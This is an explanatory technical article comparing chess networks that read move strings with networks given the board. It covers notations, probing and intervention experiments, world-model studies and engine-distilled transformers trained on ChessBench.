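# Chess networks that read move strings compared with networks given the board: representations and playing strength

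## Which chess networks are being compared, and what is each one given?

A chess network is a neural network that chooses chess moves or predicts the moves that other players choose. For most of the history of computer chess, the strong programs were not neural networks. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through vast numbers of future positions and scored them with a hand-designed formula. Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, long worked the same way, but it now scores positions with a fast neural network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that was given only the rules, started from random play and learned from games against itself.

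The chess networks compared here differ in their input format and their training signal. Move-string models receive only the list of moves played so far, as text or tokens (the units into which a model's input is split). Board-input networks receive the current position directly, sometimes with a few earlier positions. The training signal is what a network learns to predict: the next character of a game record, a human's move, an engine's score, or the outcome of a search.

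### One position in four notations

The opening called the Ruy Lopez begins with three moves by White and two by Black. Portable Game Notation (PGN), the usual text format for whole games, records it like this:

`1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5`

Letters name files and digits name ranks, so `Nf3` means that a knight moves to f3. A move without a capital letter is a pawn move. The notation normally omits the square the piece came from, so to follow `Nf3`, a reader has to know that only one of White's knights can reach f3.

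UCI notation (from the Universal Chess Interface, a protocol for chess programs) writes each move as a start square and an end square:

`e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5`

A move written as `e1g1` gives the start square but not the piece, so it is castling if a king stands on e1 and an ordinary sideways move if a rook does. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses four tokens per move, for the piece, the start square, the end square and a flag for special cases, so neither the piece nor the start square has to be inferred. Move strings therefore differ in how much the network must infer, but none of them states the current position directly. For example, the network has to infer that White's queen is still on d1 from the fact that no move has started or ended there.

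Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN) describes a single position in one line:

`r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/1B2p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 3 3`

The first of the FEN string's six fields lists the ranks from the eighth down to the first, with capitals for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. The other five give the side to move (`b`), the remaining castling rights (`KQkq`, both players can still castle on both sides), the square on which an en passant capture is possible (none), the number of plies (moves by one player) since the last capture or pawn move (3) and the number of the current move (3). *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) says that FEN is precise and minimal but "carries no history", whereas PGN preserves the order of moves but must be replayed to find a middlegame position.

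The fourth encoding is a stack of planes, 8×8 grids of numbers that a network can process much as it would an image. This is the plane for White's bishops, seen from White's side:

```
8  0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
7  0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
6  0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
5  0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0
4  0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
3  0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
2  0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
1  0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0
   a b c d e f g h
```

AlphaZero takes 119 planes of 8×8 values as input. Fourteen planes describe one position: six for the pieces of the player to move, six for the opponent's and two for repetitions. The network receives the current position and the seven before it, which takes 112 planes. The other seven hold the colour to move, the four castling rights, the move count and the number of moves without progress. After 3.Bb5, a game has had only six positions, including the starting position, so two of the eight sets of planes are all zeros.

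En passant has no plane, so the network can detect that a pawn has just advanced two squares only by comparing the current position with the previous one. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe a single position, with its 21 planes, as capturing the full state, and report a marginal gain from adding earlier positions. However, the planes they list omit en passant, so a single position doesn't quite capture the full state.

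*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) organizes the same information by square, turning each of the 64 squares into a token that holds its contents now and in the seven preceding positions. The token for b5 would record a white bishop now and an empty square at every earlier step. How much the choice of board encoding matters is a separate question from how networks given moves compare with networks given boards. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero's training worked robustly for many reasonable encodings.

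### From moves to a position

A function G connects the formats. It takes a legal list of moves from the normal starting position and returns the resulting position. G of the empty list is the starting position, and G(m₁, …, mₜ) is the position reached by applying move mₜ to G(m₁, …, mₜ₋₁). Applying the last move of the example moves the bishop from f1 to b5, passes the turn to Black and raises the ply counter from 2 to 3.

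A board-input network computes a policy f(position), which is a rule for choosing moves. To follow the same policy, a move-string model must in effect compute f(G(moves)), where G reconstructs the position from the moves. Junkin and Nathanson (2025) described the problem this way in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*. They suspected, without proving it, that f(G(moves)) is harder to learn than f alone because part of the network's capacity goes into reconstructing the board. The formula constrains only the output, so it doesn't imply that the network has a complete board in its middle layers. Shortcuts that work in common openings could produce many of the same moves.

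An ordinary program can compute G easily by looping through the moves and updating a few squares each time. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers and no such loop. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks to compute G. After every move, the network must output 64 labels for the squares and 11 for the side to move, castling, en passant and the counters. The state counts as correct only if all 75 labels are right. At the two smallest sizes they tried, about 3 and 8 million parameters, transformers did much worse than recurrent networks, which update a running state with each move.

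Many move lists can lead to the same position. The order 1.e4 e5 2.Bb5 Nc6 3.Nf3 gives exactly the FEN above. The order 1.Nf3 Nc6 2.e4 e5 3.Bb5 puts the same pieces on the same squares, but the ply counter is 1 instead of 3 because the last pawn move came later. G therefore has no inverse, so one cannot recover the game from a FEN.

This loss hardly matters for choosing a good move. The rules for legal moves depend only on what FEN records, and so does the fifty-move rule, which makes a draw available after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. The exception is repetition, since a draw is also available when a position occurs three times. Suppose the example continues 3...Nf6 4.Ng1 Ng8 5.Nf3 Nf6 6.Ng1 Ng8 7.Nf3. The Ruy Lopez position has now occurred three times. If the game instead continues 3...Nf6 4.Ba4 Be7 5.Bb3 Bf8 6.Ba4 Ng8 7.Bb5, the position has occurred only twice.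 Both games end in the same FEN, with the counters at 11 and 7, but a draw is available only in the first. A network that receives only the FEN must respond identically to both. It can therefore allow a draw from a winning position, and Junkin and Nathanson list this among the limitations of their FEN-trained models. The missing history doesn't matter in tests that never involve repetition, and *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) treats a board without history as a complete state for that reason.

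Predicting human moves is different because people carry plans from one move to the next. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a network that predicts human moves, and found that including the previous 12 plies raised its accuracy by about 3 percentage points. In *Maia-2* (2024), Tang, Jiao and colleagues dropped the history, judging its effects "anecdotally small", to reduce the compute needed for training and let the network work on puzzles that have no preceding game. Monroe and colleagues restored it for Maia-3. Accuracy rose substantially between zero and seven earlier positions, but not significantly between seven and 31. These measurements favour including history, which a move string already contains, so a move-string model has an advantage in predicting people that is unrelated to the rules of chess.

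### What the networks learn to predict

A network trained on next-token prediction learns to continue a text. Karvonen (2024) trained a small language model, commonly called Chess-GPT, on the characters of PGN records from 16 million human games (*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*). Each character is a token, so the example becomes 23 tokens. After `3.B`, a good model should put most of its probability on `b` and `c`, since 3.Bb5 and 3.Bc4 are the usual bishop moves. Training reduces −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next character, so it does not reward winning.

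Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict the move that a chosen player makes in a position. The player may be a human, as for Maia, or an engine. Next-token prediction on records of human games amounts to behavioural cloning, except that the network predicts each move character by character and must also predict the move numbers and spaces.

An action value is the estimated chance of winning after a given move in a given position. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16 to estimate this value for every legal move in a large set of positions, then trained transformers to reproduce the estimates. Training a network to reproduce what an engine computes by searching is called engine distillation. Their network plays the legal move with the highest predicted value, so choosing among Black's 30 legal moves in the example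 takes 30 evaluations. Training on action values also gives the network information about the moves the engine rejected, which training it to copy only the engine's chosen move does not.

Self-play training uses no outside player. AlphaZero's network has two outputs: a policy head, which gives a probability p for each move, and a value head, which gives an expected result v between −1 and +1. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses both. It runs many simulated lines from the current position, preferring moves that the policy head rates as likely, that have led to good evaluations, and that it has tried seldom so far. The share of simulations that went through each move forms a new set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's own. AlphaZero plays both sides by this method, with 800 simulations per move, until the game ends with a result z. Training then reduces

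(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term trains the value head to predict the game's actual result, and the second trains the policy head to match the search's move probabilities. The third penalizes large network parameters θ, with c setting the strength of the penalty. As the network improves, so does the search, which supplies new training targets. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, is trained the same way.

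A chess system can use search during training, during play, or both. Searchless play means choosing a move from the network's outputs alone. The transformers of Ruoss and colleagues play without search, although they were trained on scores from an engine that searches. AlphaZero can also play without search after training, by choosing the move to which its policy head gives the highest probability.

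### Looking inside a network and measuring its strength

A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, a small network processes each vector separately, and the results are added to the existing vectors. In models such as Chess-GPT, attention uses only the current token and earlier ones. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Chess-GPT has 512 per token after each layer, and comes in versions with 8 and 16 layers. AlphaZero also has layers and activations, but it is a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring squares instead of using attention.

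A linear probe tests whether a chosen fact can be read from a network's activations. For the square b5, Karvonen's probe multiplies the 512 activations by a 512×13 table of weights and converts the result into probabilities for 13 possibilities: empty, or one of the twelve kinds of piece. Training adjusts only these weights, not the chess model. The probe is deliberately weak. The board is not a linear function of the move text, so if a weighted sum recovers the board from the activations, the network has done most of the computation. The same probe would show little about a board-input network, because the input already contains the piece positions. McGrath and colleagues therefore probed AlphaZero for concepts such as king safety and mobility, and compared each probe with one trained on the raw input.

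A successful probe shows that information is present in the network's activations, but not that the network uses it. An intervention tests for use by changing the activations and observing the output. Karvonen subtracted the direction in activation space that the probe associates with a particular piece on a particular square, such as a white pawn on c2, while the model processed an unchanged game record. If the model relies on that representation, its next moves should be legal on a board without the pawn.

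Playing strength usually comes as an Elo rating, a number computed from results. A player rated R has an expected score against an opponent rated R′ of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R′ − R)/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76. Only differences have a meaning, and only within one pool of players at one time control. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues earned a blitz rating of 2299 against bots on the website Lichess and 2895 against humans on the same site. Lichess also computes its ratings by a descendant of Elo's method called Glicko-2, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg warn that Leela's internal ratings are not comparable with them. A gap between two papers' ratings is therefore weak evidence until one knows who the opponents were.

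### The systems

The last of the main systems is Allie, from *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024). It was trained on human games written as UCI move tokens, preceded by the players' ratings and the time control. Allie predicts the next move, the time a human would spend on it and the result of the game, and it can play with or without MCTS.

Published descriptions of these inputs sometimes disagree. Ruoss and colleagues list the input of AlphaZero and Leela as PGN because those programs receive the whole game, but the network inside AlphaZero receives planes. Zhang and colleagues describe Maia as lacking the full move history, and Monroe and colleagues mark it as having no history at all, but the original Maia paper reports 12 plies of history. The table follows the paper that introduced each system, except for Leela, where it follows Monroe and colleagues.

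Both move-string models in the table, Chess-GPT and Allie, learned from human games. The networks trained on engine scores or through self-play all take the board as input. When Chess-GPT and a searchless transformer differ in strength or in what a probe finds, the cause could be that Chess-GPT isn't given the board, that it learned from humans, who are weaker players than engines, or that it is smaller. Allie and the Maia networks offer the closest comparison of move and board input because both learned from human games, but they also differ in architecture, size and training data.

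| System | Input | Training signal | Search during play | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess-GPT | PGN characters | Next character in human games | None | Karvonen |
| Allie | UCI move tokens, ratings, time control | Human moves, thinking times and results | None or MCTS | Zhang and colleagues |
| Maia | Position with the previous 12 plies | Human moves and results, one network per rating band | None | McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg |
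| Maia-2 | Planes of the current position, both ratings | Human moves and results, with legal moves as an extra target | None | Tang and colleagues |
| Maia-3 | 64 square tokens with seven earlier positions, both ratings | Human moves and results | None | Monroe and colleagues |
| Searchless transformers | FEN as 77 tokens | Stockfish 16 action values; in variants, position values or best moves | None | Ruoss and colleagues |
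| AlphaZero | 119 planes, including seven earlier positions | Self-play: MCTS move probabilities and results | MCTS | Silver and colleagues |
| Leela Chess Zero | Board input; in recent transformers, 64 square tokens with seven earlier positions | Self-play, as for AlphaZero | MCTS | Monroe and colleagues |

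## How does a model that reads only moves work out where the pieces are?

A list of moves determines what is on every square, but working out what is on one of them can take several steps. In UCI notation, the Ruy Lopez with 3...a6 4.Ba4 is `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5 a7a6 b5a4`. The last move took a piece from b5 to a4. That piece had reached b5 from f1, where a bishop stands at the start of every game. Tracing a piece that has moved ten times takes ten such steps. PGN writes the last move as `Ba4`, which names the piece, but a reader needs to know where White's bishops stood to see that b5 is now empty. Castling and en passant also change squares that don't appear in the UCI move. For example, when White castles with `e1g1`, the rook also moves from h1 to f1.

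In familiar openings, a network could place the pieces without tracing each move, because the same pieces usually stand on the same squares. A useful test of tracing therefore needs positions from later in the game.

### Prompting with half a move

UCI notation makes it easy to test whether a model tracks the pieces, because each move is written as a start square followed by an end square, and a prompt can stop after the start square. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on games in which each square name is one token. They then gave it an unfinished game followed by a start square. After `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1`, the piece to move is a bishop, so the legal next tokens are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. A prediction of g1 would suggest that the model doesn't represent the piece on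 f1 as a bishop, while g2 would suggest that it isn't tracking White's own pawn there.

The test used 1,000 positions, each 51 to 100 moves into a game (counting each player's moves separately) and reached by a move sequence that did not occur in the training data. On average only about five end squares were legal, so a random guess would rarely be legal. The model gave a legal end square 74.0% of the time after training on 15,000 games, 92.9% after 50,000, and 97.7% after 200,000.

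Accuracy was lower, at 91.9% with 200,000 training games, when the prompt named a piece other than the one the player went on to move. Many legal moves of such a piece are pointless, and the model was trained on games between good players, who seldom make them. Some of these errors may therefore come from what the model learned about good play and not from an error in tracking the piece's position.

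Toshniwal and colleagues inserted piece letters before a random 15% or 25% of the moves in the training games, to separate where a piece stands from where it is likely to go. The test games contained only one letter, at the end. If `N` follows the moves above, the model should answer f3 or b1, where White's knights stand. The model trained on 200,000 games made no errors when the letter matched the piece that moved next, and it was right 99.6% of the time for other pieces. The illegal end squares it still predicts probably have other causes, such as a piece blocking the path or a king in check.

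The letters also gave the model extra information about the board during training, which helped most when there were few training games. With 15,000 games, they raised the share of predicted end squares that were legal from 74.0% to 88.4%, even though the test games had no letters. With 200,000 games, they changed the results by only about a percentage point in either direction.

The model also relied on the earlier part of the game. When Toshniwal and colleagues limited its attention to the latest 50 tokens, or 25 moves, the share of predicted end squares that were legal fell from 92.9% to 86.0% with 50,000 training games. With 200,000 games, it fell only from 97.7% to 95.8%. The 95.8% figure is less certain because the paper prints the same five results for a different architecture with 200,000 games, and one of the two rows may be a copying error. An LSTM, an older recurrent network that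 carries a running state forward and can't look back at earlier tokens, reached 73.8% with 50,000 games and 93.4% with 200,000.

The current position alone determines the legal moves, but the transformer still depends on old moves. This suggests that it at least partly recomputes the piece locations from the game record at each step, rather than simply carrying a completed board forward.

### Reading the board from Chess-GPT

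Prompting a model tests one piece at a time, while Karvonen used linear probes to read all 64 squares from the activations of Chess-GPT, which was trained only to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games. The 8-layer version, with 25 million parameters, made legal moves 99.6% of the time, and the 16-layer version, with 50 million, did so 99.8% of the time. Memorized games can't explain these rates. Karvonen checked a random sample of 100 games that the model played, and by the tenth turn none matched a game in the training data.

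For square i and layer l, the probe computes

P(i, l) = softmax(A(l) · W(i, l))

where A(l) holds the activations after layer l, W(i, l) is the square's 512×13 table of weights, and softmax turns the 13 resulting scores into probabilities. Karvonen fitted the weights on 10,000 games that the model had not seen and tested them on another 10,000. White's and Black's turns had separate probes, because the labels that work best describe a piece as the mover's or the opponent's.

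The best probe on the 16-layer model classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% for the best probe on a network of the same design with random weights. The baseline is high partly because empty squares are common and easy to guess. The probe made about one error in every four positions on the trained network and about 16 errors per position on the untrained one. F1 scores, which combine missed pieces with false alarms and have a maximum of 1, were at least 0.98 for every kind of piece on the trained network and between 0.47 and 0.67 on the untrained one.

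At 99.6% accuracy per square, many boards could still contain an error. If errors were independent, about 77% of boards would be correct on all 64 squares. Errors probably cluster in difficult positions, which would make the true share higher.

The board becomes readable late in the network. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 6 in the 8-layer model, while the 16-layer model didn't reach comparable accuracy until layer 12. The deeper model ended up with a slightly more accurate board (99.6% against 99.1%), but it needed twice as many layers to reach comparable accuracy. This suggests that the network doesn't compute the board as early as it can, even though doing so would leave more layers for choosing a move. Next-character training rewards only the final prediction, so it doesn't directly favor computing the board early.

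### Deleting a piece

Karvonen then tested whether the model uses this board by subtracting a piece from the activations but not from the game record. In each of 5,000 positions, the piece was one that the model had just proposed to move, such as a pawn on c2. The model then generated five new moves, and Karvonen checked whether they were legal on a board without that piece.

The subtraction raised the share of legal moves on the altered board from 40.5% to 92.0% for the 16-layer model and from 41.0% to 90.4% for the 8-layer model. Without it, the 16-layer model made illegal moves mostly because it kept trying to move the missing piece.

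The results on the original board help to rule out another explanation for this rise, that the subtraction merely stopped the model from moving that one piece. Most of its other moves would be legal anyway. On the original board, the edit lowered the share of legal moves from 99.9% to 85.4%, 6.6 points below the figure for the altered board. At least 6.6% of the moves were therefore legal only with the piece gone. Such moves land on the vacated square or pass through it, as when a queen on d3 goes to c2. The unedited model almost never made them. Deleting one piece thus changed how the other pieces moved, which is strong evidence that the model uses the representation.

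As a side effect, the edit made the other pawns less distinct in the board that the probes read out. Also, 8% of the moves were still illegal. When Karvonen searched for an edit strength for each move, about 98% of the moves were legal, but that is an upper bound because the search selected strengths that worked.

In the 8-layer model, edits to a single layer succeeded 85.5% of the time in the middle of the network, but only 7.7% at the first layer and 42.5% at the last. Later layers can probably use the game record to restore what an early edit deleted, while an edit near the output comes after most of the computation.

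The finding may not hold for chess models in general. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models and concluded that in most of them, the board that a probe read from the last layer had no causal role in the model's next prediction.

### The Othello precedents

Karvonen's experiments extended earlier work on Othello, in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opposing discs that they enclose. Othello game records list only the square played on each move, not which discs flipped. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on such records, and used small nonlinear networks as probes to recover the board from it. These probes had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised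 Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) raised the accuracy of linear probes from about 75% to 99.6% by labelling each disc according to whether it belonged to the player to move.

Nanda and colleagues also traced part of the computation. In the first layer, attention copies the names of the squares already played to the current position in the sequence. A probe separated empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before this step and 98.9% after it. One step is enough because an occupied square in Othello never becomes empty again. In chess, pieces leave their squares, so you can't tell from a list of visited squares which ones are occupied now.

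The board directions in Othello-GPT also share a structure. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced the 192 directions (64 squares with three possible contents each) with one vector per square, one vector per content and a matrix that binds squares to contents. This probe still reached 99% accuracy, with 43% fewer parameters. Edits based on it, including edits to several squares at once, changed the predicted legal moves with almost no errors. The network therefore seems to represent squares and their contents as separate, reusable components.

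### Enough of the board to move legally

Karvonen concluded that a language model can develop a "world model" of chess. The term can mean that the network represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves, which the deletion experiment supports for Chess-GPT. In a stronger sense, it can mean that the network relies on the board to generalize to new tasks, and some of the Othello evidence counts against this.

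Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT's activations often gave the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board, so the network must have had some way to find those moves without the whole board. Editing its internal board still changed its predictions in endgames, however. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and saw the results as stronger support for an internal board. Their best-trained models made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time when predicting one move. When the models produced two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%.

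In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested the stronger claim by observing how networks learn new tasks. They gave every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled move sequences, and repeated this 100 times with different random labels. A network that generalizes by board should give the same answer for two move orders that lead to the same board, whatever the labels. It should not consistently give the same answer for two different boards. Vafa and colleagues scored both properties from 0, for an uninformative network, to 1.

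A transformer trained on Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. Without Othello training, the same transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore made it more likely to treat different boards as equivalent, mainly when they had the same legal moves. The trained transformer scored 0.46 for telling those boards apart, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves.

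Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to output the board. Recurrent Mamba networks often produced a board that was wrong in places but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one. Vafa and colleagues suggest that such networks recover only "enough of" the board to work out which moves are legal.

This test has its own limits. It used only openings of up to ten moves, all reorderings of one another, so that a network couldn't succeed just by noting which squares had been played. It also measures what a network learns readily from 100 examples, and a network can hold information that such brief training doesn't use. Prior training on Othello moves did help on larger tasks that depend on the board. For instance, it raised the transformer's accuracy at judging which player had more discs from 75.4% to 95.6%.

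The results from the two games are compatible because the experiments answer different questions. Karvonen's probe shows that the activations contain nearly the whole board in a simple form. The deletion experiment shows that the model uses at least part of it, one piece at a time, to choose moves. Neither experiment shows whether the model would rely on the board when learning something new. Vafa and colleagues address that question, but only for Othello. They also point out that when several descriptions of a game can be read from the same activations, an ordinary probe can't show which one the network uses.

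There is reason to expect a chess model trained on human games to represent more of the board than it needs to find legal moves. A model that only had to find White's legal first moves could ignore most of Black's position, since White would have the same 20 moves if Black's rook on a8 and knight on b8 changed places. But to predict what a good player does, a model needs to represent the opponent's pieces as well. Karvonen's probes identified the opponent's pieces almost as accurately as the mover's own. F1 scores were slightly higher for the mover's pieces, for all six kinds in the 8-layer model and five of the six in the 16-layer model. Legal moves might have a little extra influence on what the network represents, which would explain this pattern, but the differences are under two points and could have other causes.

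### Training networks to output the position

Probing is an indirect way to measure how well a network can reconstruct a position, because a linear probe misses information stored in a more complicated form. *Chess-World-Model*, which Walker and Lyons first posted in May 2026, uses the position itself as the training target, described by 75 labels. Each move is a single token that specifies the start square, the end square and any promotion. The training data are 10 million human games from Lichess, and every position in a game provides a training target.

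Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent networks, SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. They used three test sets of 10,000 games each. The first contained new human games, which averaged 69 moves counting both players. The second contained games in which both sides chose legal moves uniformly at random, and these averaged 328 moves. The third contained the same random games cut to the lengths of the human ones. Random play follows the same rules but produces positions that people rarely reach, so a network that relies on habits of human play should do worse on it. The table gives the percentage of positions in which all 75 labels were correct.

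| Network | Human games, 8M parameters | Human games, 35–43M | Random games at human lengths, 8M | Random games at human lengths, 35–43M | Full random games, 35–43M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 74.44 | 99.96 | 39.10 | 97.38 | 72.93 |
| SLiCE | 96.57 | 99.95 | 74.65 | 96.60 | 73.46 |
| Mamba-3 | 98.13 | 99.99 | 81.62 | 99.03 | 81.13 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.12 | 99.96 | 88.43 | 98.71 | 61.19 |

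On human games, the transformer's accuracy rose from 26.7% with one layer to 74.4% with two and 99.9% with four. This fits the idea that tracing pieces through the game takes several steps, but the larger networks were also wider, so depth may not be the only cause. About 17% of the move sequences in the human test set also occurred in the training data, but the largest transformer still got 99.95% of positions right on the rest, so repeated openings don't explain the high scores.

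Walker and Lyons's transformer, with four layers and 18 million parameters, got every label right in 99.86% of positions, so a small transformer can reconstruct the position almost perfectly from move strings. The 25-million-parameter Chess-GPT also read only the moves of Lichess games, and a linear probe got 99.1% of its individual squares right, a much lower standard than getting the whole position right. The most likely reason for the difference is that Walker and Lyons's model was trained to reconstruct the position, while Chess-GPT was trained to predict the next character, which rewards an accurate board only where it improves the prediction. However, the two experiments also differ in notation, and a linear probe may understate what Chess-GPT represents.

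Random games were harder even when they were the same length as human games. The largest transformer got about one position in 2,500 wrong in human games and about one in 38 in random games. Every move token in the random games also occurs in the training data, so unfamiliar moves don't explain the difference. Part of the accuracy on human games must depend on regularities in how people play.

The recurrent networks' advantage at small sizes depends on how they update their running state, which they multiply by a matrix at each move. In a simpler version of SLiCE, the matrix can only rescale each number in the state separately. The full version can mix numbers within small groups, which seems better suited to moving the contents of one square to another. It was 5 to 22 points more accurate on random games of human length, although it also had more parameters. The update method may help explain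 why the LSTM of Toshniwal and colleagues did worse than their transformer while these newer recurrent networks did better, but Walker and Lyons also had 50 times as many games and trained directly on positions. They trained each final network only once, so the small differences among the largest networks may not be reliable.

In the full random games, errors increased as the games went on. The largest transformer got 99.99% of positions entirely right in the first 20 moves, 90% between moves 80 and 100, 73% between moves 240 and 260, and almost none after move 400. But between moves 400 and 420, it still got 96% of individual labels right, so a typical position contained about three errors.

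Most of the errors were in piece placement and the two move counters. The largest transformer had all 64 squares right in 81% of positions and both counters right in 85%. The labels for castling, en passant and the side to move were all correct in 98%. Gated DeltaNet placed the pieces more accurately, at 87%, but had both counters right in only 66% of positions, which accounts for much of its low score on full random games. Human games rarely reach high move numbers, so some of the collapse in very long games probably comes from missing training examples of those numbers rather than from misplaced pieces.

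## How does a network learn chess from positions scored by Stockfish?

A network given the board doesn't have to reconstruct the position, so its training can concentrate on judging moves. Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers to predict Stockfish's scores, a method called engine distillation. Stockfish computes each score by exploring the moves that could follow, whereas the transformers have to estimate it in a single pass.

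### The ChessBench dataset

Ruoss and colleagues downloaded 10 million human games played on Lichess in February 2023 and extracted about 530 million unique positions. Stockfish 16 then spent 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion action values, about 29 per position, and would have taken roughly 8,864 days without parallel computing. They released the data as ChessBench. The positions come from human games, but the network never learns to predict the players' moves.

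Stockfish's scores are in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A standard formula from Lichess converts them into a chance of winning:

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An even position gives a win probability of 50%. An advantage of one pawn gives 59.1%, three pawns 75.1% and ten pawns 97.5%. The first extra pawn adds about nine percentage points, while going from 10 pawns ahead to 13 adds less than two. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it gives the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score. Ruoss and colleagues recorded all such cases as 100%, which made it hard for their networks to finish won games.

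Better labels would probably not have helped much. In a smaller experiment with a 9-million-parameter network, Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish ten times as long per move, and the network's score on 1,000 chess puzzles fell from 84.0% to 83.3%. With that many puzzles, a difference of about a point could be chance.

### Scoring one move at a time

The network reads a FEN string in which every field has a fixed length. A dot stands for each empty square and fills unused places in the other fields. After 3.Bb5 in the Ruy Lopez, the input looks like this, with spaces and a line break added for legibility:

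```
r.bqkbnr pppp.ppp ..n..... .B..p... ....P... .....N.. PPPP.PPP RNBQK..R
b KQkq -. 3.. 3..
```

Each character is a token, for a total of 77. (The paper's appendix gives the ply counter only two characters, which would make 76, but the counter can reach 100, so it probably has three.) In an ordinary FEN, a reader has to add up digits and letters to find a piece's square, whereas here b5 is always the 26th token. One more token specifies the move to be scored, out of 1,968 possible UCI moves. To evaluate Black's reply 3...a6, the network receives the position followed by the token for `a7a6`.

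Its output is a probability for each of 128 bins, which divide the scale from 0% to 100% into steps of about 0.8 points. Training minimizes

−Σ q(z) log P(z | position, move)

where P(z) is the probability that the network gives to bin z, and q(z) is the target. A plain cross-entropy loss would set q to 1 for the bin that contains Stockfish's value and to 0 elsewhere. Probability placed one bin away would then be as useless as probability at the other end of the scale. Ruoss and colleagues instead used a smoothed version called HL-Gauss, which spreads the target over nearby bins in the shape of a normal curve. The curve's standard deviation is three quarters of a bin. If Stockfish's value lies in the middle of a bin, that bin gets about half of the target probability, each neighbour 23% and the bins beyond them 2% each. (The paper prints the standard deviation as about 0.05 on a scale from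 0 to 1, but with 128 bins its formula gives 0.006.)

The loss function and the number of bins made little difference. In the smaller experiments, training with HL-Gauss gave a puzzle accuracy of 82.0%, compared with 80.6% for plain cross-entropy and 80.8% for ordinary regression on the win percentage. Accuracy stayed between 83.0% and 84.4% as the number of bins varied from 16 to 256.

The system plays the legal move whose predicted distribution has the highest mean. It needs an ordinary chess program to list the legal moves, because ChessBench contains no scores for illegal moves and the network's outputs for them are arbitrary. When Ruoss and colleagues let the action-value network choose among all 1,968 moves, it picked a legal one in only 0.5% of ordinary test positions. A network of the same kind trained to predict Stockfish's best move picked a legal one in 99.5%. Both networks read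 the same FEN, so the difference comes from the training signal. Chess-GPT had to learn which moves are legal because it was trained to predict moves that people had played.

### Size, data and depth

The main test is a set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles with difficulty ratings from 399 to 2867. A network solves a puzzle only if it finds every move of the solution. Monroe and colleagues later tested the released networks on the same puzzles.

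| Parameters | Layers | Numbers per token | Puzzles solved, Ruoss and colleagues | Puzzles solved, Monroe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9M | 8 | 256 | 88.9% | 86.2% |
| 136M | 8 | 1,024 | 94.5% | 92.7% |
| 270M | 16 | 1,024 | 95.4% | 94.2% |

The second set of results ranks the networks in the same order but is 1.2 to 2.7 points lower, for no stated reason, so gaps of that size between papers shouldn't be given much weight. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters halved the failures in the original test, and doubling the size from there removed about a sixth of the remaining failures. The largest network also needs a lot of computation because it scores every legal move separately. Monroe and colleagues estimate 427 billion arithmetic operations per move, assuming 20 legal moves.

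Large networks also need a lot of data. With only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more overfitted, improving on the training positions while getting worse on new ones. The overfitting stopped at 100,000 games. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used the same labelling method on a small scale. Its 7-million-parameter action-value transformer solved 12.7% of the puzzles after training on 10,000 games and 24.3% after 100,000. The 9-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues solved 83.3% of the first 1,000 puzzles after training on a million games. More data probably explains only part of that jump. Ye and colleagues seem to have kept the causal attention of a language model, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones, whereas Ruoss and colleagues let every square draw on every other.

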